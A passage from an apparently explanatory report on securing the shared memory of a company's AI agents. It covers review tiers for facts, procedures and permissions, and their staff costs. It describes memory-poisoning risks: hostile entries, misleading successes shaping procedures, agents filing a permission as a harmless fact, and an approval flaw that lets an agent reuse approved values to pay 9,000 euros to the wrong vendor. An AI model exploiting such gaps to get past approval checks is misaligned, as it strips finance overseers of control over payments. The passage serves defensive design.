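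None of the researchers' 12 hostile entries became trusted. This is encouraging, but the test was small, and the researchers left attacks tuned against the live reviewers for later work. In a simulation with 120 users, sharing endorsements cut the number of approvals each user had to give by 38%. The company can't copy this directly because five agents can't supply ten endorsements. All the agents in each group also used the same model family, and in the simulation the risk rose when reviewers made the same mistakes.

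### Facts, procedures and permissions

Both sides are right about some entries. A wrong holiday date wastes an hour, while a wrong refund rule loses money, so it makes little sense to review them equally. Dhanyamraju and Raghav also recommend human approval for consequential changes. The company could divide its entries like this:

| Kind of entry | Example | How it becomes trusted | What agents may do with it |
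|---|---|---|---|
| Fact with small consequences | The warehouse's holiday hours | Automatic checks and random samples | Answer questions and plan work |
| Procedure | How to reissue an invoice | Approval by the person who runs the process, after a trial run | Follow the steps with their existing permissions |
| Permission or payment detail | Which refunds need no approval; a vendor's bank account | Approval by finance, in a system that agents can't edit | Request a payment, which the payment program checks |

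An entry's place in the table should depend on the harm it could do if it were false. A bank account number is a fact, but a false one can send money to a thief. Procedures need a person's approval because a few misleading successes can shape a procedure, as in SkillPoison.

In the permission design by Jiang and colleagues, a user sees the exact value and approves it for one named tool, and the agent can then reuse that value with that tool. The approval doesn't tie the values in a request to each other, so if finance approved a refund of 40 euros to Vendor 17 and one of 9,000 euros to Vendor 3, the agent could later send 9,000 euros to Vendor 17. Each payment approval should therefore cover the vendor and amount together and work only once.

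This division would take roughly three hours of staff time a day, assuming the 200 entries consist of 180 minor facts, 15 procedures and 5 permissions. Sampling the facts would take 40 minutes, checking false alarms 18, and reviewing the procedures and permissions 125, at five minutes per procedure and ten per permission. Minor facts would reach other agents within minutes, and only the other 20 entries would wait for a person.

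The weak point is sorting entries into categories. An agent that categorizes its own entries can file a permission as a fact, so the gateway should choose the category and treat doubtful entries as permissions. The gateway will still make mistakes. If it files "Refunds for Vendor 17 need no approval" as a minor fact, the automatic checks may promote the entry within 15 minutes, and the finance agent may request a refund because of it. The payment program would find no matching permission in the finance system and hold the payment, but the sales agent could still repeat the claim to a customer.
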